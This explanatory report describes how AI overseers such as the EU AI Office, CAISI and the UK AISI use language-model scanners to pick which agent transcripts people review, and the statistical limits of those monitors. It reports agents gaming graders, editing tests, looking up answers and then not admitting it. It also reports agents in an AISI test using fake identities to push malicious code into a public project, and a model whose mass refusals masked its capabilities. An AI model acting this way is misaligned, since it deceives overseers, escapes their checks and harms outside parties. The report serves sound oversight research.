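# Overseers Using AI to Decide Which AI Systems Get Human Scrutiny

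## What it means for a model to choose what overseers read

Triage means sorting cases by urgency when there are more than people can attend to at once. Tax agencies, for instance, have long used scores to choose which returns to audit. Bodies that test or regulate artificial intelligence now have more material than their staff can read. A single test of an AI agent, a model that carries out long tasks with software tools, can produce thousands of transcripts, each a full log of the agent's messages, reasoning, tool calls and results. These bodies also receive developers' safety filings, incident reports and complaints from the public. Some overseers have begun to use a model to choose what people look at first.

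An overseer here is any body that tests, inspects or regulates others, with or without legal powers. A triage model is a model whose output determines which items people examine, in what order or how closely. It may be a large language model that reads transcripts or a simple statistical score based on past inspection results.

AI overseers are new, so most of the evidence on triage comes from tax offices, workplace inspectorates, drug and bank regulators, and benefit agencies. That evidence only partly applies to AI oversight. A transcript is free text, unlike the numbers in fixed boxes on a tax return, and the system that wrote it may have been able to detect that it was being tested.

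### Ordering, depth and closure

The mildest use of a triage model is to order a queue. People still read everything, but they start with the cases most likely to be a problem. Hutt City Council in New Zealand does something close to this, according to *Responsible AI in Action* (2026), the Ministry for Regulation's guide for the country's regulators. The council's AI assistants summarise correspondence and make a first pass over compliance and licensing cases, so that staff can route them and get to the riskier ones sooner. Authorised officers still make the statutory decisions.

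A model can also set the depth of review. The OECD's *Governing with Artificial Intelligence* describes a system that Germany's Federal Statistical Office is developing to find passages of draft laws that affect compliance costs and predict whether those costs will be low or high. Software will calculate the costs predicted to be low, and staff will estimate the others by hand. The system is for law-making rather than enforcement, but it has the same structure and the same danger, since an expensive rule that the model misclassifies as low-cost will not get the careful estimate.

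Finally, a model can close items unread. Anything below some score goes into the archive and no person opens it.

The same mistake does more harm at each step, first delaying a review, then making it shallow, then preventing it. If new items arrive faster than staff can work through the queue, nobody reaches the bottom, and an agency that believes it is only ordering cases is also closing some of them.

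### Who oversees AI, and what reaches them

The European Union has the most elaborate arrangement. Its AI Office, part of the European Commission, enforces the EU's AI Act against providers of general-purpose models. According to the Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, since 2 August 2026 the office has been able to demand information, request access to models for evaluation, require measures against risks, issue fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover and ask a provider to withdraw a model. Most providers of the most advanced models have signed a code of practice that specifies much of what they send the office.

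Signatories to the safety chapter of the *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) commit to giving the AI Office a Model Report by the time they put a model on the market. The report covers the model's capabilities, the provider's reasons for judging the risks acceptable and all the relevant evaluation results. Signatories update it at least every six months for their most capable models, with some exceptions. They also report serious incidents. The first incident report is due within two days of the provider learning that its model was involved in a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, within five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for other serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. The provider then sends updates at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and a final report within 60 days after that.

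The AI Office also receives material from outside the companies' compliance departments, through a complaint tool for the public, a whistleblower tool and a channel for firms that build on other companies' models (European Commission, *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*, 2026). It sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, with extra questions for providers of the riskiest class of model (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). By November the Commission was pressing OpenAI and Anthropic on how many safety incidents they had had and what they had changed since (Uuk, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, 2026).

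The staff for all this is small. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) gives the size of the responsible unit in its title. Days later, *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (McNeil, 2026) reported that the Office was adding 38 people to monitor AI companies. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* relays a recommendation from the policy group Pour Demain that at least 160 people supervise general-purpose models by 2030.

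The US federal government tests AI models through the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a division of the Commerce Department. By November 2026 it had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, and its staff were reporting informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026). The government asks companies to share previews of powerful new models before release, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*, so it chiefly gets access to models. California, New York and Illinois have instead passed laws on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, which AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares. California may ask for more, since in November the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) announced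 next steps on mandatory safety standards and oversight.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is a government research body, not a regulator. It tests models, and the transcripts of those tests make up much of what it has to read.

Overseers have more reason to use triage on some of this material than on the rest. The code's safety chapter applies only to what the European Commission calls a "small number of providers", so Model Reports are long but few, and a few dozen specialists can probably read them. Transcripts are too numerous for that, as public complaints would be if many arrived. This may be why none of these bodies appears to have announced using a model to rank developers' filings, while government testers have described using scanners, which are language models or text searches that check transcripts for a named behaviour.

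The silence about filings is weak evidence, though, especially for the United States. The federal centre has stopped publishing its research, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026). The White House finalised a voluntary framework for testing models in August 2026 but had still not released it in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. When Protect Democracy sued for the records, the government handed over 132 pages with nearly everything of substance greyed out (Marcus, 2026, *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*). An agency that worked this way could use a model to rank filings for years without anyone outside knowing.

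### Ten thousand transcripts

Under the EU code, a Model Report includes at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, and the AI Office can ask for "a sufficiently large number" more. Suppose it asks for 10,000 transcripts from one evaluation, or a testing institute produces that many itself. In 100 of them, the agent did something seriously wrong, such as cheating on the task and hiding it, but the staff don't know how many there are. They run a scanner over all the transcripts, and it flags 80 of the 100 bad ones and 5% of the 9,900 good ones.

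| | Bad | Good | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 80 | 495 | 575 |
| Unflagged pile | 20 | 9,405 | 9,425 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

Recall is the share of truly bad items that the triage model flags, here 80 out of 100, or 80%. Precision is the share of flagged items that are truly bad, here 80 out of 575, or about 14%. The unflagged pile is the set of items that the triage model doesn't send for close human review.

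The precision is only 14% mostly because bad transcripts are rare. In a batch with only 10 bad transcripts, the same scanner would flag 8 of them and about 500 good ones, so its precision would fall below 2%. If the scanner gives a score, an overseer can move the cut-off. A lower cut-off catches more bad transcripts but also sends staff more false alarms.

The effect of missing the 20 transcripts depends on how the scanner is used. If it only orders the queue, staff read them late. If it decides how closely staff read each transcript, they skim the 20 and may miss an agent that hid what it did. If it closes transcripts without human review, staff never read them.

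### Selective labels and the random sample

Once the staff have read the 575 flagged transcripts, they can work out the scanner's precision but not its recall, which depends on how many of the transcripts they did not read are bad.

Suppose that in a second batch the scanner again flags 575 transcripts, 80 of them bad, but the unflagged pile holds 400 bad ones instead of 20. Recall is now 80 out of 480, or 17%, yet the staff's files still show 575 transcripts read and 80 confirmed bad. The staff can't tell from these files whether the scanner misses a fifth of the misconduct or five-sixths of it. An overseer learns the truth only about the items it chose to examine, a problem statisticians call selective labels.

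The problem gets worse if the overseer uses those findings to improve the scanner. The new version gets better at recognising the kinds of misconduct the old version caught, but it has no examples of the kinds the old version missed. The OECD notes that authorities already use the results of past inspections to target future ones. This practice is sensible, but it is also how the feedback loop begins. The Ministry for Regulation says that a predictive system trained on inconsistent or unfair decisions tends to repeat and amplify the pattern.

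One way to avoid this problem is to label examples before building the model. In Italy's Lazio region, a project supported by the OECD collected two million restaurant reviews from TripAdvisor, and people sorted 5,000 of them by hand according to whether they mentioned poor hygiene or food poisoning. The project then trained a model to find such reviews, so the examples it learned from did not depend on earlier inspections. But the labels recorded what diners wrote, and reviews may never mention a dirty kitchen that makes nobody ill.

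The more general remedy is a random sample: items that the overseer examines by lot, whatever their score, to measure what the triage model misses. Say the staff draw 500 transcripts from the unflagged pile of 9,425. With 20 bad ones in the pile, they should expect to find about one. There is a chance of roughly a third that they find none. The simple formula, which treats every draw as independent, is

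(1 − 20/9,425)^500 ≈ 0.35,

and the exact figure for drawing without putting transcripts back is about 34%.

A sample with no bad transcripts lets the staff put an upper limit on how many remain in the pile, but it doesn't show that none do. If the pile held about 55 bad transcripts, a sample of 500 would miss them all only one time in twenty. So after finding none, the staff can say with 95% confidence that no more than about 55 remain, and that the scanner's recall is at least about 59%. That bound is loose given how much they have to read. To have a 95% chance of finding even one of the 20 bad transcripts, they would need to read about 1,300 transcripts.

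A sample of 500 is large enough to tell the two batches apart, however. If the pile held 400 bad transcripts, the sample would include about 21, and the chance of it including none is negligible. A modest random sample is therefore a good way to learn that a scanner has failed badly, which is what an overseer most needs to know, even though it is a poor way to find the last few bad transcripts. This assumes that the staff recognise a bad transcript when they read one. If they miss the same subtle cases as the scanner, the sample will make the scanner look better than it is.

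The five samples per evaluation in the EU code are too few for anything like the calculation above. If 1% of transcripts are bad, five chosen at random will include no bad ones about 95% of the time. Five may be enough for the code's stated purpose, which is to help the AI Office interpret the results and understand the risks, but the Office has to use its right to ask for more if it wants to do such a calculation.

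### The case for triage and the case against

The main argument for triage is that it finds more bad transcripts in the same reading time. At twenty minutes each, one person would need about two years to read all 10,000 transcripts, but about five weeks to read the 575 flagged ones. Reading 575 transcripts chosen at random would also take five weeks, but would turn up about six bad ones instead of 80. Spot checks do worst on rare conduct. If some dangerous behaviour occurs in five transcripts out of 10,000, a random sample of 500 will miss all five about 77% of the time. The Ministry for Regulation and the OECD argue more generally that regulators have limited inspectors and should send them where the risk is.

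The practical results are less clear than the arithmetic. The OECD says regulators are at an early stage, with few exploring or piloting AI. Hutt City Council's main reported benefit, a saving of about half an hour per person per day, began as a working assumption. The council says it has partly realised this saving and tracks it through usage data and surveys. Time saved doesn't measure how many cases were missed, and the ministry's account of the council gives no figure for those.

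Much of the case against letting a model choose what overseers read concerns which bad transcripts it misses, rather than how many. Suppose a scanner catches 80 of 100 bad transcripts. If the 20 it misses are a random sample of the misconduct, the overseer still has a fair picture of what the agent does. But the 80% recall is an average over all kinds of misconduct. If the missed transcripts are all of one kind, such as a form of sabotage that nobody included in the scanner's instructions, recall for that kind is zero, and reading the flagged transcripts won't reveal it. A random spot check finds few bad transcripts, but it is as likely to select a transcript with an unfamiliar kind of misconduct as one with a familiar kind.

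People also read differently when a model has read first. The Ministry for Regulation warns of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it, and says that having a human in the process is necessary but not sufficient. In the example, reviewers open 495 false alarms to find 80 real cases, which is tedious and easy to do badly. A subtler risk is that people may treat unflagged items as clean although no one has looked at them.

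Those being overseen may also learn what a scanner looks for and change that instead of their conduct. Some of the selection also happens before the overseer has anything to scan. Under the EU code, the developer draws the random samples and decides which other transcripts matter enough to include. If the overseer then takes a random sample of what the developer sent, that sample can't show what the developer left out. In an open letter summarised by Uuk, The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain complain that the most demanding duties rest on providers' own declarations, and they urge the EU to build the capacity to verify them.

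The Ministry for Regulation insists that accountability stays with the authorised decision-makers and never passes to the tool or its vendor. That rule is easy to apply to the 575 transcripts that somebody read, but harder to apply to the other 9,425, because nobody decided on them individually and someone had only set a cut-off beforehand. Official advice to American agencies on algorithmic enforcement has to address the same problem.

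How much weight these objections carry depends on what the overseer would do without the model. Compared with reading every transcript, using the scanner misses 20 bad ones. But if staff can read only 575, random reading would miss about 94, so an objector has to argue that the scanner's 20 are worse ones to miss. That may be true, but overseers can find out only by reading some unflagged transcripts, which will look like a waste of time day to day. If staff can read 575 transcripts in all and move 100 of those readings from the flagged pile to a random sample of the rest, they give up about 14 confirmed cases and gain, on average, a fifth of one. This gives an office that reports its performance in cases found a strong incentive to drop the sample.

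## Government AI testers that scan agent transcripts with language models

CAISI in the United States and AISI in Britain have published accounts of how they use language models to choose which transcripts people read. They use the models this way mainly to check their own tests. A test result can misrepresent what an agent is capable of if the agent refused to try the task or copied the answer, and the transcript usually shows whether either happened.

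### How CAISI built its tool

In 2025 CAISI searched the logs of its past agent tests for cheating. Hamin and Edelman, who wrote up the work, define cheating as a model exploiting a gap between what testers want a task to measure and how they built it, so that the score is no longer a valid measure. Reading every log by hand was impractical, and spot checks would have found little, since the rate of successful cheating on one benchmark (a standard set of test tasks) was only 0.3%.

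The tool described in CAISI's *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* (2025) sends each transcript to three language models, along with a rubric and some facts about the task, such as the agent's original score and the intended solution. The rubric lists the likely kinds of cheating on that benchmark, with examples of what to count and what to ignore, and includes an "other" category. Each model returns the categories that apply, a confidence from 1 to 10 for each, a justification and the numbers of the relevant messages. The tool averages the three models' confidence scores, and CAISI reported the cases that averaged 5 or more.

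Averaging the models' scores reduces the effect of one model's mistake, but it may also drop cases that only one model flags. If a missing score counts as zero, a case that gets a 10 from one model and no score from the other two averages 3.3, which is below the cut-off.

CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* describes how staff reached this design by trial and error. They began with deliberately "overzealous" scanners, telling the models to flag, for instance, any internet search or any successful solution that differed from the expected one. Then they read the flagged cases, discarded the false alarms and rewrote the rubric. When the models disagreed about a case, staff took this as a sign that a rule was unclear. They also saved their own verdicts and tested later versions of the scanners against them.

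Some of the scanners' errors came from missing context. The models struggled to tell from a transcript whether the agent had passed the task, so staff added the score to the prompt. The models also mistook legitimate solutions to hacking puzzles for shortcuts, and CAISI found that giving the models the official write-ups for comparison made them much more reliable.

Starting with a broad scanner makes sense because staff can see and remove false alarms but can't see the cases the scanner misses. Narrowing it afterwards is riskier because each time staff tighten a definition to remove false alarms, they may lose some real cases too. Staff can detect this from their stored verdicts only if the lost cases resemble ones they have already caught.

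### What the tool found

Hamin and Edelman sort the cheating into solution contamination and grader gaming. In solution contamination, the agent finds information that gives away the answer and that it wouldn't have in the realistic setting the test imitates. One example comes from Cybench, a set of 40 puzzles from past hacking competitions. The agent solves each puzzle by finding a secret string called a flag. CAISI found that OpenAI's GPT-5 had looked up a published walkthrough of one puzzle and submitted the flag it gave.

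In grader gaming, the agent satisfies the automatic marking program without doing the task. The task in CVE-Bench is to break into a server through a specific known flaw in its software, but the marking program checks only for an effect, such as the server no longer responding. GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, passed by flooding the server with data until it stopped responding, without using the flaw.

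| Benchmark | Kind of cheating | What agents did | Logs with a successful cheat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybench | Solution contamination | Looked up answers online | 0.3% |
| SWE-bench Verified (repairing real software) | Solution contamination | Read a newer version of the code | 0.1% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Grader gaming | Disabled checks or wrote code to fit the tests | 0.2% |
| CVE-Bench (CAISI's internal version) | Grader gaming | Crashed the server | 4.8% |

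Hamin and Edelman present these rates as lower bounds. Some are based on very few cases. On SWE-bench Verified, five models each tried 498 tasks once, and the tool found two successful cheats of one kind and five of the other. The higher rate on CVE-Bench reflects the benchmark as much as the models, since it has only 15 tasks and several models found the same loopholes in a few of them.

People checked every successful cheat that CAISI reported, so these figures should contain few false alarms. Unsuccessful attempts to cheat were much more common. Every model tried to guess a Cybench flag on at least one task, and some did so in most of their attempts, though it never worked. Some models edited the tests that would mark their work, which also failed because the scoring system restores those tests before marking. These failures don't affect whether a score is valid, but they matter to an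 overseer who wants to know what a model does when it can't solve a task honestly.

The search also exposed faults in CAISI's rules. Staff had never told agents not to look up Cybench answers. They had banned agents on CVE-Bench from looking up any additional information about the flaw, although they thought downloading the source code was reasonable. CAISI rewrote these instructions, took its coding tests offline and limited internet access in its hacking tests. The new rules also reduced the scanner's false alarms, presumably because the models had a clearer standard to apply.

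CAISI looked for some kinds of cheating because others had already reported them. For example, SWE-bench users had noticed that agents could find future fixes in a project's stored history, so staff searched for that. They found that Anthropic's Opus 4 had looked at later changes in a few cases, but never at the solution to its task. To catch loopholes that nobody has reported, the tool depends on its "other" category and on the comparison with the intended solution.

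### What AISI learned from 6,390 transcripts

AISI usually reports test results as pass rates. As its *Transcript analysis for AI agent evaluations* points out, these show how often an agent failed but not why. To see how much this mattered, AISI staff studied 6,390 transcripts from nine unnamed models, each run ten times on each of 71 private hacking tasks. Many transcripts were more than 10,000 words long.

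The staff first read a sample of failed attempts at ten tasks and noticed that a model they call B4 kept refusing. They then plotted the length of every transcript. About 30% of B4's transcripts had roughly 800 messages, and in those, 95% of the model's messages were some version of "I'm sorry, but I can't comply with that". B4 usually entered the refusal in the tool for submitting flags, which it called 60,000 times in 710 attempts. The test software treated these refusals as wrong answers.

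B4 had not engaged with the task in at least 30% of its attempts, so AISI could not tell from the score whether it was able to solve the tasks it had refused. Mistaking refusal for inability is unsafe when testing for dangerous capabilities, because a model that scores poorly may still be capable if someone can get around its refusals by rewording the request.

A usage-policy warning from the developer appeared in 31% of the transcripts of another model, B5. Three older models from the same developer were supposed to call a tool in every message but did so in fewer than three-quarters of them. On tasks that no model solved, these three often declared the task impossible or asked the user for help. The newest model from each developer almost never gave up in these ways, so the older models' scores may have understated their ability more than the newer models' scores did. If so, some of the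 apparent progress between generations came from newer models giving up less often.

In this study, a person spotted the refusals, a plot of transcript lengths showed how common they were, and a keyword search confirmed it. AISI used a language-model scanner only on transcripts from twenty tasks, half of them solved and half unsolved. The scanner, GPT-4.1, read one message at a time and checked it for a given statement, such as a claim that the task couldn't be solved. It had been less reliable when staff gave it whole transcripts. It was given only the agent's commentary, not the agent's tool calls or private reasoning, so it would have missed an agent that wrote one thing and did another.

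The staff spot-checked the scanner's positive and negative results, but said a statistical check would have been better. Scanning 90 of the longest transcripts for one statement cost about £30, so scanning all 6,390 would have cost at most about £2,100. A person reading 250 words a minute would need 40 minutes to read a 10,000-word transcript, and more than two working years to read 6,390 of that length. Scanning is therefore cheap, and the main expense is having people read enough transcripts to know whether the scanner is right.

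### A shared pipeline

Researchers from AISI, CAISI, the testing group METR and several other organisations turned this kind of experience into a general procedure in *Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026). The steps are to define the purpose, put the logs in a database, read some of them, turn the question into specific signals, build a scanner, validate it and use the results. The paper illustrates the steps with a search for refusals in hacking tests.

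The example runs on Inspect Scout, open-source software that AISI built with the firm Meridian Labs. AISI's *A pipeline for transcript analysis using Inspect Scout* describes its built-in scanners for refusals, failed commands and signs that a model is aware of being tested. CAISI's *Analyzing Transcripts from AI Agent Evaluations* says that CAISI helped shape the software's features. Sharing tools makes it easier for the two governments' testers to compare results, but if both rely on the same ready-made scanner, they will miss the same things.

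Preparing the logs means removing faulty runs, putting the data in a standard form and adding context such as intended solutions. This step determines what people can find later. Dubois and colleagues keep only completed runs in the refusal example. That is sensible for measuring refusals, but an overseer looking for harmful conduct might be especially interested in a run that ended abruptly.

A scanner in Inspect Scout can be as simple as a text search or a single yes-or-no question that a language model answers about each transcript. To find refusals, Dubois and colleagues first searched for the words "dangerous", "not able" and "sorry". This found a few, but models refused in many different ways and some used none of these words. So the researchers had a language model sort transcripts into four categories, from no refusal to persistent refusal. In early trials, the scanner sometimes continued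 the hacking task instead of judging the transcript. Scanners also sometimes report things that aren't in the transcript, so the researchers advise making them cite the messages they rely on.

Small choices in the code can determine which transcripts go unflagged. Meridian Labs' *Inspect Scout* documentation includes an example of a hand-written scanner that prompts a model to judge whether something went wrong, then checks the first word of the reply. If the reply doesn't begin with a word, the scanner records that nothing went wrong. A "Yes" in bold type would count as a no, because it begins with asterisks in the raw text. The software's standard scanner checks the format of replies more strictly, but any overseer that writes its own scanner needs to decide how to handle transcripts that the model failed to judge.

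### What a small labelled set can show

Testers validate a scanner by comparing its results with labels people have given the same transcripts. Dubois and colleagues advise testers to label borderline cases and examples of every category. Ideally, the labellers haven't seen the scanner's results. If a scanner reports only its hits, testers should also label some of the transcripts it did not flag.

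Their refusal scanner did extremely well. On 400 labelled transcripts it had an F1 score of 0.998. F1 combines precision and recall in one number:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

A score this high requires precision and recall of at least 99.6% each. But a refusal is one of the easiest things to recognise in a transcript, and a single researcher did the labelling. The paper also names GPT-5 as the scanner but then attributes the result to Sonnet 4, so it is unclear which model produced the score. This matters because the paper advises testers to validate a scanner again whenever they change its model.

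The researchers also changed the scanner after seeing the results. Some agents had given up and blamed an unsolvable task or a broken environment, so the researchers widened their definition of an indirect refusal to include this. They then ran the new version on the same labelled set. The correction is sensible, but measuring how well the new version works requires a fresh set of transcripts.

How much a labelled set can reveal about recall depends mainly on the number of bad transcripts in it. Suppose a set contains n bad transcripts, drawn at random from all the bad ones, and the scanner catches every one. The lower 95% confidence limit on its recall is then

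0.05^(1/n)

With 10 bad transcripts, this perfect result shows only that recall is at least 74%. The lower bound is about 90% with 30 bad transcripts and 97% with 100.

These numbers are easy to reach for refusals but much harder for cheating. At the rate of cheating CAISI found on Cybench, a random set of 400 transcripts would contain about one successful cheat. To get 30, people would have to label around 10,000 transcripts, which is the work the scanner was supposed to save them.

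Testers can work around this problem by adding known or artificial bad transcripts to the set, but the measured recall then applies only to familiar kinds of misconduct. If every bad transcript in the set came from the same scanner's earlier hits, its recall on the set would be 100% no matter how many others it had missed. For rare conduct, Dubois and colleagues suggest it is better to run a much broader scanner first and have people label what it flags. Testers can then measure how many of the bad transcripts found this way the narrower scanner also flags, though both scanners may miss the same cases. The paper lists the right size for a validation set as an open question.

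### How often models cheated in AISI's tests

By mid-2026 AISI was finding far more cheating than CAISI had, partly because it counted more things as cheating. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* counts any attempt to reach the goal by a shortcut that was forbidden or outside the scope of the task, whether or not it worked. All of its results come from hacking tests in which agents had to find a flag and were not prompted to cheat.

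A language model, which AISI calls a monitor, read the reasoning and actions in each run and labelled both the whole run and individual actions. Staff revised the monitor several times to reduce false alarms. They also tested it on examples of cheating that people had found by hand, to estimate how much it missed.

AISI published the rates for five models in a chart. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives the percentages, and The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* reports 475 runs for each model.

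| Model | Developer | Runs with a detected attempt to cheat | Approximate number of runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | OpenAI | 14.1% | 67 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 12.6% | 60 |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 11.4% | 54 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Anthropic | 9.1% | 43 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Anthropic | 7.8% | 37 |

That makes about 261 of 2,375 runs, or 11%. The agents searched the internet for solutions, attacked systems other than the target and probed the test software for the answer. More capable models did not consistently cheat more or less often, and AISI thinks the rate depends a lot on how developers train their models.

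The ranking is less certain than it looks in the table, because the monitor may have missed a larger share of cheating for some models than for others. The evidence differed between models. AISI did not have full access to the reasoning of GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, and Opus 4.7 rarely wrote down any reasoning for the action that counted as cheating. If the monitor caught 90% of GPT-5.4's attempts but only 58% of Opus 4.7's, the two models would have cheated equally often.

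Staff later asked the models whether they had done anything suspicious or forbidden. The models did not reliably admit that they had, and they called their actions wrong less than half the time. Often they acknowledged the action but said it was allowed. AISI accepts that this may sometimes have been a misunderstanding, and it doesn't use the word "cheating" to imply an intention to deceive.

The models' written reasoning was not a reliable guide either. The Decoder reports that Opus 4.7 left no reasoning in 87% of cheating cases and that GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning gave no sign of the unauthorised action in 40%. In some runs the model considered whether an action would be cheating, then took it anyway. An overseer that receives only a model's reasoning, or its account of its own conduct, would miss much of what AISI found by also looking at actions.

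Cheating on this scale can make a test nearly useless. METR tried to estimate how long a task GPT-5.6 Sol could complete, measured by how long the task takes a person. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests more than any model before it*, the estimate ranged from 11.3 hours to more than 270 hours, depending on how METR treated the attempts to cheat. METR did not consider any of these figures reliable.

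AISI also reviews transcripts by hand for the capability results it publishes. To the best of its knowledge, those results include no undetected cheating. But AISI would not know about cheating that both the monitor and the human reviewers missed.

### What nobody knows about recall

Of these tools, only the refusal scanner has a published score that lets readers calculate recall. CAISI gives no recall figure for its cheating tool. AISI estimated its monitor's miss rate using cheating that people had already found, but its post doesn't state the result.

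Checking only the transcripts that the tool flags can't show how many cases it missed, a problem known as selective labels. The cases that people confirmed on Cybench would fit a true rate of about 0.33% if the tool caught 90% of all cases, or 3% if it caught 10%.

*Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026), a later study, suggests that the difference could matter. It describes an experiment by the security company Dreadnode in which 22 models attempted 23 hacking tasks, with individual audits of all 1,518 runs. Without any instruction against cheating, the models passed 41.5% of tasks on average but solved only 26.1% honestly. So about 15% of runs ended in a successful cheat, roughly fifty times the rate that CAISI found on Cybench. The models and test set-up were different, and CAISI's archive included many older models that may have been less able to cheat successfully, so the gap does not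 show how much cheating CAISI's tool missed. To find out, CAISI would have to read a random sample of the logs that its tool did not flag, and its write-up mentions no such sample.

Kouremetis also found that the strictest instructions cut the cheating rate from 33.0% to 8.5%, but the remaining cheating shifted away from web searches and towards probing the test infrastructure. A scanner tuned mostly on web searches would have become less useful as the cheating rate fell.

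Testers who run more than one scanner can roughly estimate recall without reading every unflagged transcript. Ecologists estimate fish populations in a similar way. Suppose one scanner finds 40 real cases and another finds 30, with 24 in common. The second scanner caught 24 of the first one's 40, which suggests that its recall is 60%. If its 30 cases are 60% of the total, there would be about 50 real cases, of which the two scanners together found 46. This calculation assumes that the scanners' errors are independent. If they tend to miss the same cases, as similar language models may, the true total is higher.

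Testers sometimes discover a problem without scanning transcripts. On 28 July 2026, AISI's security staff noticed unusual data leaving one of its test systems. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents had taken unsanctioned action against real people and organisations on the internet in 10 of 122 runs of a hacking test. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used fake identities to press for its approval, but a human maintainer rejected the code. This behaviour had begun on 25 July, but AISI had no monitoring designed to watch the test as it ran. Staff examined the runs only after the alert, using automated scans and expert review, and found 19 unsanctioned actions.

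AISI said it would also audit past evaluations for similar behaviour that might have gone unnoticed. By October it had added real-time monitoring and tighter internet controls and had resumed most of its testing, according to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). Monitoring during a test can stop an agent before it does harm, which a later scan can't do, but it still depends on recognising the conduct.

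Even a good estimate of recall would soon go out of date. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) calls the effectiveness and limits of many monitoring techniques "poorly understood". *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026) reports that, in pre-release tests of new models, many of the properties that make agents possible to monitor were weakening, some faster than expected. A scanner that did well on last year's agents may therefore miss more in this year's transcripts, and testers will find out only if people keep labelling new transcripts, including ones the scanner did not flag.

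## Experiments on models that judge other models

CAISI's cheating tool averages scores from three language models, which helps when one of them makes a mistake but not when all three make the same one. Tax agencies face less of this risk because the formula that scores returns has little in common with the people who file them. A language model that reads an agent's transcript was often trained on much of the same text as the agent, so both may accept the same bad argument. When two models fail on the same items more often than chance would predict, statisticians say their errors are correlated.

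### Whether models fail on the same items

Two accurate models agree on most questions simply because both are usually right. If each is right 90% of the time and their errors are unrelated, both will be right on 81% of questions, so raw agreement reveals little about shared mistakes. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, designed a measure called CAPA that removes the agreement due to chance:

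CAPA = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Observed agreement is the probability that two models choose the same option on a multiple-choice question, given the probability each assigns to every option. Chance agreement is how often two unrelated models with the same accuracies would agree if they spread their wrong answers evenly over the wrong options. For example, two models that are each right on 80% of four-option questions would agree 65.3% of the time by chance (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 ÷ 3). If they agree 80% of the time, their CAPA is (0.8 − 0.653) ÷ (1 − 0.653), or about 0.42, compared with 0 for unrelated models.

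The researchers then had nine models judge free-text answers by 39 models to 8,707 hard exam questions, without an answer key. The researchers measured the 39 models' actual accuracy with multiple-choice versions of the same questions. All nine judges gave higher scores to models that resembled them, and the correlation between similarity and score averaged 0.84. Part of this is legitimate, because better models deserve higher scores and also resemble capable judges more. After the researchers controlled for accuracy, the correlation fell to between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge. One judge from Alibaba's Qwen family marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of those from a larger Llama model made by Meta, although the Qwen model scored 41% on the multiple-choice questions and the Llama model scored 51%.

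Goel and colleagues also sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those from other developers in its group. The mistakes were more alike in the more accurate groups, and the difficulty of the questions explained little of this trend. All these models date from early 2025 or before, so the trend may have changed since.

*Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) points out that CAPA doesn't account for some wrong answers being more tempting than others. On a trick question, most models that fail will choose the same wrong option, and CAPA counts this as similarity between the models. This objection matters for the claim that models think alike, but it matters less to an overseer, who will miss a bad transcript whether two scanners overlooked it because of their training or because it would fool almost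 anyone.

The pattern also appears in a much larger set of models. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, looked at questions that both models in a pair got wrong. On a leaderboard of 71 models, pairs gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, against 33% for random guessing. On another of 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same developer agreed more often on these questions. On the smaller leaderboard, sharing a developer added about 2 percentage points to the rate of agreement, while a rise of one standard deviation in either model's accuracy added more than 5. A model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer on 99.9% of the questions that both failed, though the researchers knew of no public connection between the two.

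These figures don't transfer directly to scanners, because a scanner often answers only yes or no, and two such scanners always agree when both are wrong. The overseer needs to know how often this happens. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measured shared errors among nine judges from seven developers. Each judge read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. A hundred people had labelled each pair, and their majority view counted as correct. All nine judges were wrong on 51 pairs, whereas unrelated errors would have produced fewer than one such pair on average.

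Kohli converts the average correlation between judges' errors, r, into the number of independent judges that a panel of k judges is worth:

effective judges = k / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

Nine judges with a correlation of 0.391 are equivalent to 2.18 independent judges. An overseer who added more similar judges could never raise that number above 1/0.391, or about 2.6. The panel's majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single judge. Independent judges of the same quality would have reached about 94%. Even when all nine judges gave the same answer, it was wrong 9% of the time.

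The human labellers disagreed on some of the sentence pairs, so a few of these "errors" may be matters of opinion. But Kohli found a similar figure, 2.0 effective judges, when the panel had to pick the better of two answers. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reports 3.51 effective judges for a different panel of ten.

### What shared errors do to a second scanner

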